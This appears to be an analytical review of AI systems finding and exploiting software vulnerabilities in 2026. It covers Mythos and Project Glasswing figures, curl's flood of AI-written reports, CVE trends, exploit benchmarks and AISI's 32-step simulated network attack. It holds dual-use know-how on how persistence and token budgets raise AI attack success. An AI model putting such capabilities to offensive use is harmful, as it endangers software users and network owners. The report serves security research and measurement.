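The much larger search of open-source projects gives the best figures on precision. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical severity. By May, six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real vulnerabilities but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Lbath and colleagues consider this expert-level precision, on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

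The figure is impressive for such a wide search. But it covers only flaws that the model itself rated as serious, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 1,752 were chosen at random. Precision could be quite different among the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings.

### Better attempts or more of them

Both the model and the scale of the search changed between Big Sleep and Mythos, so one can't tell from the number of finds which mattered more. The most useful comparison gives several models the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues did this by running each model once from each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 projects that OSS-Fuzz already tests. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595.

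That makes one run of Mythos a little over twice as likely to crash something, so two runs of the older model might match one run of Mythos, except on flaws the older model can't find at all. These totals don't show how many such flaws there were. Mythos also caused more serious crashes, but this depends partly on skill at building exploits. Anthropic didn't publish the cost per run. If Mythos worked longer each time, some of its advantage was persistence within a single run.

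Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148, even though the flaws from the earlier search had already been removed. However, the second search involved Mozilla itself, and neither side published how much computing each search used. The increase could come from a better model, a bigger search or both.

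Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the finds as a whole in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Partners used Mythos through Project Glasswing, which came with up to $100 million in credits, so they may have found more vulnerabilities mainly because they searched more. Epoch AI thinks Mythos clearly improved on earlier models at building exploits, but is unsure whether it discovers more for a fixed budget. In discovery, the more evident gains are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although Mythos found no entirely new class of vulnerability.

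Epoch AI also points to curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos produced five reports on curl, of which one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. A model with much deeper insight should have found some flaws that those tools couldn't, unless curl had hardly any left.

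Mythos may not lead on other kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested 17 configurations on a web flaw that lets one user open another user's records. Mythos came 15th by the share of known flaws it found, and an open-weight model that cost $4.29 per run beat it on both that measure and precision. The comparison is rough, because Semgrep scored Mythos with a different method and ran it inside a product set up to look for many kinds of flaw. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says it is untrue that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He offers no test of his own, and the 7,000-run comparison is evidence against him, at least on memory errors and relative to older Anthropic models.

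### Small models shown the right code

AISLE's finding that all eight of its models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in isolated code was the most direct challenge to the idea that these discoveries need a very strong model. But AISLE had told the models that the function handled data from the network and where the faulty length came from, which is a large part of the answer. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole chain of mistakes in one try, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 worked out most of it. Most of the others missed at least the wrap-around, and Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

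These results count against a simple ranking in which only strong models find the hard flaws. AISLE calls models' ability to find flaws "jagged" and argues that the advantage lies in the system around the model. It expects many cheap models reading all the code to find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

A reader then noticed that one of the small models still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function after the fix. AISLE tested six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but a model that calls every function vulnerable would do the same. On the repaired code, they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times.

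At that rate of false alarms, the earlier example of 10,000 files with 20 flawed ones would produce over 6,600 false reports. Real code would probably produce fewer, since most of it looks less like flawed code than a newly repaired function does. Still, a cheap model makes reading code less expensive but can greatly increase the work of checking reports. AISLE accepts this and says it is why the system needs a good checking stage. Semgrep objects in *Mythos* that finding a known flaw again means little without false-alarm rates or evidence that the same method works elsewhere.

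The costs of the OpenBSD search support the earlier objection that AISLE had skipped most of the work by choosing which code to examine. The successful run cost under $50 and the whole search nearly $20,000, so almost all the money was spent on runs that didn't find the flaw. AISLE had described its experiments as narrower than a search of a whole codebase, but it expected a well-designed scaffold to isolate the code automatically.

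AISLE then built a simple scanner to test this. *System Over Model* reports that the scanner, working through a whole codebase without hints, found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, even with a very small model. It also found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. Finding the FreeBSD flaw this way answers much of the objection for that flaw, but it doesn't show that the scanner could find the OpenBSD flaw, which is harder. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently ran the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 files from the relevant part of FreeBSD. Both models seemed to miss the flaw until a second run.

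AISLE's own record, which it also uses to market itself, is further evidence that a good search can make up for a weaker model. The company says it has used a range of models since mid-2025 to find flaws in widely used software, including all 12 that OpenSSL, heavily scrutinized since Heartbleed, fixed in one security release. Fort adds in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company found three more FreeBSD vulnerabilities after Anthropic had finished its own search there. Different systems evidently miss different flaws, but this doesn't show which system is better, since Anthropic's may also have found flaws that AISLE's would miss.

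In Vidoc Security's tests, the public models Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw and one in the cryptography library Botan, but neither fully identified the flaws Mythos had found in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library. They might have done so with more attempts. Finding the FFmpeg and OpenBSD flaws more likely took insight than finding the FreeBSD one, which was caused by a single unchecked length.

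### Why published finds overstate typical runs

Companies describe in detail the best finds from many attempts, chosen after the results are in. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this about their OpenBSD flaw and warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". If "several dozen" other findings means 30 to 50, the search cost at most about $400 to $700 per finding, and well over 90% of runs added no new finding. Few other searches are reported in enough detail for even this rough estimate.

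The emphasis on memory errors also makes the systems look better than they are, because these errors are easy to confirm. Anthropic's researchers reported no false alarms from FFmpeg for that reason. Carlini's loop also found a serious flaw that doesn't cause a crash in Ghost, a publishing system for websites. But nobody has published a success rate for such flaws from searches as large as Anthropic's.

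Severity ratings were lower when the reviewers were less closely tied to Anthropic. In April, the company's contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had confirmed the severity of only 62.4% of the flaws rated high or critical. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings in Anthropic's public ledger with those of the software's maintainers. The model had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. The three figures measure slightly different things, and Garrity's comparison covers only findings with both ratings.

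His check also found 202 fixed vulnerabilities and 245 withdrawn reports in the ledger, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its reports were real. The ledger is poor evidence for or against that claim, since Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes at the time and a withdrawn report isn't necessarily a false one. In 18 cases the maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it, so other people were finding some of the same flaws.

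Secrecy can also make the discoveries look less impressive than they are. In April, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, so Anthropic could describe very few of them, and the best may still have been secret. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some undisclosed reports. When it releases those reports, the fingerprints will prove that they were written by April, but until then outsiders can't judge how good the flaws are.

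## What maintainers and public vulnerability records show

Companies choose which discoveries to publish, but the maintainers of a popular program receive bad reports as well as good ones. The best-documented case is curl, the data-transfer program in which Mythos Preview found a single low-severity vulnerability. Its maintainers publish every security report after closing it, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has blogged about them throughout.

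### curl before and after its bounty

curl started a bug bounty in 2019, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. By then the reports had become much worse. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, wrote that about two reports arrived each week and that only about 5% of that year's had described a real vulnerability. He classed about 20% as "AI slop", meaning plausible text that a language model had written and nobody had checked. He suspected AI in many of the others but couldn't prove it, so the 5% is the success rate of everyone who wrote to curl, with or without AI.

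LWN, a Linux news site, describes how Stenberg tried to stop unchecked AI reports. He added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day, and publicly shaming them helped only a little. Curl ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. Stenberg blamed people more than AI, which had only made it easy to submit reports. The reporters searched without a validator and left the checking to curl's small team.

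In March curl began taking reports through HackerOne again, without paying for them. In April 2026 posts, including *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg wrote that the slop had gone and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities had returned to 15% or 16%, slightly above the 2024 level. He thought almost every report now involved AI, judging by the wording and by detailed duplicates that people writing separately would not produce.

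Ending the bounty could also explain why the reports improved. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 20 March 2026 that obvious slop had been rarer since the payments stopped. Losing the worst reporters would raise the share of good reports, but it would not produce more good ones. Two reports a week, with 5% of them real, come to one vulnerability every ten weeks, while four a week at 15% come to about six. When Stenberg asked on social media, people from more than 25 projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and wolfSSL, said they saw the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who receive many reports were probably the most likely to answer.

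By late May, reports to curl had increased to more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*. The three releases from June to October fixed 18, 9 and 24 vulnerabilities, together more than a fifth of the 239 that Stenberg, in *curl 8.23.0*, counts over the project's whole history. In April he had guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November the team had confirmed 81.

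The maintainers could barely keep up. They refused all vulnerability reports in July so they could rest. Since late October, they have asked people to report minor flaws in public, hoping outsiders will help assess and fix them.

### Real problems that are not vulnerabilities

In November, OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects whose maintainers sign up, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five of them and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs, and following the advice in the fourth would have created the vulnerability it warned about. About 91% of the claims therefore identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Firefox's maintainers had found a similar gap between real problems and vulnerabilities in Anthropic's 112 reports.

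OSS Scanner rated 44 of the flaws low severity and one medium, so the disagreement was mostly about whether very minor flaws count as vulnerabilities. curl had recently become stricter about this, which makes the 11% hard to compare with the 15% or 16% from spring.

wolfSSL, a cryptography library, is at the other extreme. Lbath and colleagues cite a figure of 97% for the share of reports its maintainers confirmed, taken from a wolfSSL post about an Anthropic initiative. Those reports presumably came from one sender that had checked them first, whereas anybody with an account could write to curl. wolfSSL's maintainers may also apply the word "vulnerability" more freely. The gap between 5% and 97% therefore probably depends more on who was reporting and who was judging than on how capable the models were.

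Stenberg writes that AI tools find new instances of known kinds of error and that he has seen no new kind. Many recent reports depend on strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. curl has 278 command-line options, so a tool that tries enough combinations will keep finding some that misbehave. Finding flaws this way looks much more like persistence than insight.

One discovery fits that description less well. In September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported a use-after-free in the way curl handles some uploads. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could use it to run code on the user's computer. The curl team rated its severity high, a rating it had given only two other vulnerabilities since 2021.

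The Mythos scan of curl in May covered the relevant part of the program and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. If the flaw was already there, Mythos missed it and OSS Scanner later found it. That could be due to a better model, more attempts or luck, and Stenberg doesn't know which model OSS Scanner uses. Whatever the reason, one clean scan by a strong model had not shown that curl was free of serious memory errors.

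### The rise in CVE records

One project can't show whether the whole field changed. Lbath and colleagues, three of whom work at the US standards agency NIST, searched public records for a wider change. They used the 304,028 records published since 2018 in the CVE catalogue, as it stood on 31 October 2026. To measure how quickly people fixed and attacked flaws, they used Chrome's bug tracker, collections of public exploit code, and 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme run by the security company Trend Micro. They also used the US cybersecurity agency CISA's catalogue of flaws known to have been attacked. Their paper appeared in November 2026 as a preprint, without peer review.

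| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 (2025) | 89,749 |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% (2025) | 56% (July to October) |
| Share of credits going to first-time finders | 51% (2025) | 70% |
| Median days from report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 in every year from 2016 | within the same range |
| Median days from CVE record to listed attack | 2 to 5 in every year from 2022 | within the same range |
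| Median days from CVE record to public exploit code | 1 to 2 (2020 to 2025) | 5 |

The number of records more than doubled, with most of the growth coming after January. Organisations published 4,302 records in January and 16,949 in October. Two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft, so a change in one issuer's habits could affect the total a good deal. But the count also rose at about two thirds of the largest issuers and for every class of vulnerability, so changes in filing habits alone are unlikely to explain the growth.

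Vulnerability records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after growing at most 1.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have benefited most from AI discovery. Owners are well placed to search broadly because they can read all their code and fix what they find without convincing anyone else.

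The rise in severity is harder to attribute to AI. With the mix of issuers held fixed, the share of records rated critical or high was already growing by about four percentage points a year, from 38% in 2023 to 46% in 2025. It then jumped to 57% in the second half of 2026. But records that named an AI system as the finder were no more severe than other records from the same issuers. If AI were finding especially serious flaws, the difference should appear first in those records.

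From July to October, people also reported critical or high-severity flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of this increase followed the overall rise in records, though the share of old flaws among those with a known age grew by 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers could date most Linux kernel flaws but only 2% to 3% of the others.

The number of people and organisations credited with finding vulnerabilities rose from 3,987 to 10,326. First-time finders' share of credits fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then rose to 70%. This is what one would expect if AI let people with little experience find vulnerabilities. But the study treats any name not credited in an earlier record as a first-time finder, so an experienced researcher with a new pseudonym or employer could count as one. Stenberg says many people who report to curl use pseudonyms. Also,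 only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder.

### How much of the rise came from AI

Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder. The number of such records grew from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, and this growth accounts for about 4% of the increase in all records. Lbath and colleagues call this a lower bound because most records don't name any tool. curl's experience supports this, since Stenberg thinks nearly all its reporters use AI but says they rarely name the tool or model.

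The timing also suggests that AI played a large part. January's total was only slightly above the monthly average for 2025, and the surge began around the time HackerOne and curl noticed a wave of AI-assisted reports. But more people were also searching, and news coverage of AI discoveries may have led organisations to look harder at their code with all their tools.

The monthly number of records nearly quadrupled between January and October, but the share crediting AI hardly changed. If AI had produced most of that growth and been credited as often as before, the share should have risen steeply. Perhaps finders stopped mentioning AI as it became ordinary, or vendors scanning their own code credited nobody. Otherwise, discoveries made without AI must have grown almost as fast. The researchers say that AI's share of the changes "remains to be determined".

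### Fixes and attacks at the old pace

The records don't clearly show that overworked maintainers are taking longer to fix flaws or that attackers with better tools are exploiting flaws sooner, though one might expect both.

The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a vulnerability, and the median fix has taken between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, but it is based on only 28 fixed cases. Chrome took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix bugs reported by outsiders in 2026, compared with 50 days from 2020 to 2023. It took 16 to 26 days when the report credited AI.

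These medians include only flaws that somebody fixed, so a growing backlog of unfixed reports would not affect them. The Zero Day Initiative sample also contains no reports that credit AI, so it can show whether the flood has slowed other work, but not how quickly vendors deal with the flood itself.

Attack times are based on flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record. Half of these reached the list within 2 to 5 days, and 24% to 30% were on it on or before the day of the record, much as before. But this comparison covers only records published up to mid-July, before the months with the most records. Public exploit code appeared slightly later than in earlier years.

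The security company Mandiant, by contrast, reports that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, and then to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that attackers typically attacked before a patch was available. Most of that fall came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, so AI can't have caused that part. Lbath and colleagues suggest that the pace in their own data may have stayed steady because defenders are coping with the extra findings, or because attackers aren't yet using AI on a scale that the catalogues capture.

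### Which reports get fixed

Lbath and colleagues also compared how often reports from different programmes led to a fix.

| Programme | How reports reach the owner of the code | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | Through the owner's normal workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | Selected reports to outsiders | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Selected reports to outsiders | 87 | 94% |
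| FuzzingBrain | Selected reports to outsiders | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | Bulk reports to outsiders | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet (Trail of Bits) | Bulk reports to outsiders | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by a security firm | Bulk reports to outsiders | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk reports to outsiders | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | Bulk reports to outsiders | 1,060 | 12% |

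Selected reports led to fixes 58% to 94% of the time, compared with only 5% to 26% for bulk reports. AI is not the only reason for the gap, since syzbot, an automatic fuzzing service for the Linux kernel, had a low fix rate before people used language models to search for vulnerabilities.

The comparison is rough, however. XBOW's figure dates from June 2025 and leaves out reports that programmes had accepted but not yet resolved. Anthropic's figures stop in early November 2026, and many of its reports may have been recent. The outside firm's check may not be the only reason Anthropic's 5% and 25% differ, because the firm may have received the more serious findings. The researchers warn that the programmes also differ in their targets, accuracy and severity, so the method of reporting can't explain the whole gap.

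curl's experience with OSS Scanner suggests that bulk reports can do well when the recipient wants them. The 45 claims arrived together, but before November was over the maintainers had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real problems. curl had signed up for the service and had an active team, and the email included ways to reproduce the flaws and, in many cases, suggested patches. Some patches were almost exactly right, though most fixes still needed human work. Stenberg was nevertheless considering whether to leave the service, because so many of the findings were trivial.

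### Signs of breadth and signs of insight

None of these counts directly measures how AI found the vulnerabilities. Fast growth across many kinds of software is consistent with breadth, but a better model would produce it too. The rise in first-time finders is just as ambiguous, because a strong model may give a newcomer the insight to find a difficult flaw.

Where flaws turn up is more informative. A broad search should find the most flaws in neglected software, while greater insight should make the biggest difference where experts and fuzzers have already looked. Recorded flaws have increased in both, in the many smaller projects for which GitHub issues records and in Chrome, Windows and the Linux kernel, which are among the most closely examined programs in the world. The owners of those three were also well placed to search far more, so the growth there could still be the result of more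 attempts.

Duplicates could be better evidence, because independent finders tend to converge on flaws that their shared tools can easily find. Stenberg sees many detailed duplicates, and he thought that if curl hadn't asked for the OSS Scanner results, other people with capable tools would probably have reported the same flaws. Lbath and colleagues describe a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks of each other and that attackers tried to exploit before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw they found with a language model as already public. Other people now seem to rediscover flaws far more often than the old estimate for privately held zero-days suggested.

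Frequent duplicate reports suggest that many of today's finds don't require rare insight from the person reporting them. The models could still have such insight, because thousands of people may be using the same capable model. CVE records usually omit how many people reported a flaw, but curl's published reports include duplicates. Researchers could use them to check whether severe flaws get fewer duplicate reports than trivial ones, as expected if severe flaws are harder to find.

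curl's long series of AI scans can't separate better models from more searching either, because each scan used a different tool on a different version, and the earlier ones had already led to fixes. AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes before Mythos arrived, so it had fewer easy bugs left to find.

### Whether the bugs are running out

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched existing code. Lbath and colleagues point out that this assumes vulnerabilities are sparse enough to run out. They cite one older study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Mythos still found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, so a decline under one search method doesn't mean that no vulnerabilities remain.

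Stenberg proposed a test for curl in April 2026. If AI tools had found nearly all the old mistakes, new reports should mostly concern recent ones, and both the average age of reported vulnerabilities and the number of bug fixes should fall. Neither had started to fall, although he admitted that one project is weak evidence.

The rate of bug fixes in curl shows no clear decline in more recent releases either. The project fixed about 5.8 bugs a day in the seven weeks before its April release, 4.7 before the June release, 4.3 in the period that included the July pause, and 6.7 before the October release. New features and even fixes also introduce new bugs. Stenberg notes that whenever curl announces fixes, people use AI to search for similar flaws that the fixes missed, as Google's team did with SQLite.

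The broader records match curl's on this point. Monthly CVE totals were still rising in October, and severe flaws over ten years old were being disclosed more often than in 2025. Lbath and colleagues see no sign that vulnerabilities are running out in the code they could date.

But flaws could be running out even as the totals rise, because the amount of searching has risen too. If people search four times as much and find twice as many flaws, each search finds half as many as before. Fuzzing tools also find fewer bugs for the same amount of searching once they have found the easy ones. Nobody publishes how many runs or how much money went into the CVE totals.

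The severity of newly found bugs may fall before their number does. In May, Stenberg thought new curl bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, and by November OSS Scanner was mostly sending him trivial ones. But only two months earlier, it had found one of curl's worst flaws in years.

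## Tests of exploitation and long attacks

Until early 2026, AI systems did much worse at building exploits and carrying out multi-stage attacks than at finding flaws. They then caught up quickly, first on exploits and a little later on long attacks, at least in tests where no person defends the network.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

In March 2026, after Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Anthropic called the model "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Its researchers had asked Opus 4.6 to build exploits from flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs programs embedded in web pages, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In April they gave Mythos Preview the same task, and it built 181 working exploits in 250 attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so an attacker would have needed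 a further exploit to take over a real user's computer.

The same change of model made much less difference to discovery than to exploitation. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many crashes in the same number of runs, while the success rate for exploits rose roughly a hundredfold or more. In XBOW's own tests, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to build the parts of an exploit and join them into a complete attack.

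Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. It couldn't make the same comparison for discovery because it found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. Some of the difference between the two skills may therefore come from the lack of a hard enough discovery test.

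The gap between finding and exploiting flaws is clearer in open-weight models. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos in targeted tests of finding flaws. GLM-5.2 did far worse on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. ExploitBench gives credit for each stage from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 averaged 24.4%, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI 32.2%, and the leading US models 76.2%.

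The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never got as far as running its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest US models did so on an average of 20.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* repeats the company's own figures, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym and 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and 78.0%. CyberGym probably understates the difference between the two models, because Epoch AI suspects that the best models have essentially reached its ceiling. It also gives agents a description of each flaw, so it measures their ability to trigger flaws more than their ability to find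 them.

A stricter comparison by Anthropic, which counted only end-to-end exploits, showed a smaller gap. GLM 5.3 built them in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. If each model had 410 attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about four times in ten. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, had therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview, a restricted model from four months earlier. At a 12% success rate, an attacker needs about eight attempts per exploit on average, and can make them all in private with a downloaded model.

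An exploit is a short chain, since each stage depends on the one before. But an attacker with a copy of the program can retry every stage without alerting anyone and see immediately whether the code ran. These conditions favor persistence, so exploit building was likely to improve quickly once a single attempt had some chance of success. The ability to write exploits also helps with discovery. Epoch AI credits it with part of Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate, since a working exploit proves that the flaw is real.

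High scores on old flaws can mislead. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026, fell from 100% to 39% when a benchmark was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The model may have learned about the old flaws in training, or the new tasks may be harder.

### Large programs and long reasoning

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) tested six models on 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid more than $1.5 million in bounties for the Chrome flaws, so skilled people had thought them worth finding. For each flaw, the agent had to write a program that triggered it. This meant working out a route through millions of lines of code, whereas CyberGym gives agents a fuzzing harness with one narrow entry point.

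OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 58% of the 344 tasks, and the open-weight GLM-5 solved 13 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 often ran out of time but solved most of the tasks it finished, so a longer limit might have raised its score considerably. On the browser flaws, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 tended to solve different tasks. GPT-5.5 submitted fewer, more confident answers, while Opus 4.6 submitted many speculative ones. The work also uncovered two previously unknown flaws in V8, one of which earned a $20,000 bounty.

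Lee and colleagues call these tasks "long-horizon" because they take a great deal of reading and reasoning, though each one ends when the agent triggers a single flaw. The results show that an agent can work on a hard problem for a long time, but a network attack also requires it to use each success to reach the next machine.

### The 32-step attack

AISI has tested models since 2023, and for several years it mainly used CTF tasks. These test skills in isolation, and Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that they also lack realism and poorly represent defensive monitoring. AISI therefore built its own cyber ranges. The first, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would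 need about 20 hours. Its experts planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them in a chain, so there is always a complete route to the end.

In most of the tests, an agent could use up to 100 million tokens per run. That many tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Model | Results published (2026) | Average steps out of 32 | Runs completed |
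|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | July | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | July | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* announced the first complete run in April 2026. A newer version completed six runs a month later, up from three, though the gain could be chance, because two equally good versions would differ by three or more about one time in four. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview had got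 stuck in its ordinary office-computer part. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has a similar benchmark called CyScenarioBench, which counts only fully completed attacks. Epoch AI lists scores of 36.7% for Mythos 5, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. By then Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score on the main single-task benchmarks. In mid-2026, long attacks were still clearly harder for the best models than single tasks, but the models could complete some of them.

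### Where the runs stalled

Given the overall average of 22 steps, the seven runs that the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete ended after about 18 steps on average. They could have failed because small risks of failure added up over many steps or because one step was too hard.

If all 32 steps were equally difficult, a model would need a success rate of about 96% per step to complete 30% of runs, and about 98% to complete 60%. Opus 4.6's results don't fit this assumption well. A model that averaged 16 steps of equal difficulty would complete about one run in five, and would fail ten times in a row only about one time in ten. More likely, a few difficult steps held Opus 4.6 back.

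AISI's charts also suggest this. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, and then stalled. Failing a step in the range only uses up tokens, so a model that stays at one step has probably tried several approaches. AISI cautions that the charts can't show whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for that step or could no longer keep a long plan going.

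### What larger budgets buy

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment with Irregular that measured how much models gain from longer runs. Until late 2025, extra tokens seldom helped much, because many models lost track of what they had done or couldn't recover from a failure. Models released around November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

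Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain required a larger increase in budget, much as in fuzzing. As runs got longer, the cost per success fell and then rose. AISI thinks that beyond some point the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or hit a problem it can't solve. An attacker would then do better to start over.

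In July 2026, *Beyond Success Rate* found the same pattern with newer models. Success at offensive tasks rose steadily with spending, while on defensive tasks the strongest models were near their best after about 20 uses of a tool. Persistence therefore helped attackers more than defenders in these tests.

Persistence helps only if the model can get past the hard steps, though. A full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, cost about $1.19, so some 70 runs would cost as much as one run of Opus 4.6. But it didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if all 70 runs stall at the same step, they achieve no more than one. Repeated attempts would help much more with Kimi K3, which completed one run in ten. At that rate, 22 attempts would give an attacker about a 90% chance of at least one complete run, provided that failed runs had no consequences.

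### AISI's trend and its revisions

AISI also estimates how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI makes this estimate for the best model at each date and fits an exponential curve to the results.

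In November 2025 the institute estimated the doubling time at eight months, and the UK government repeated this figure in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Tasks would grow nearly threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

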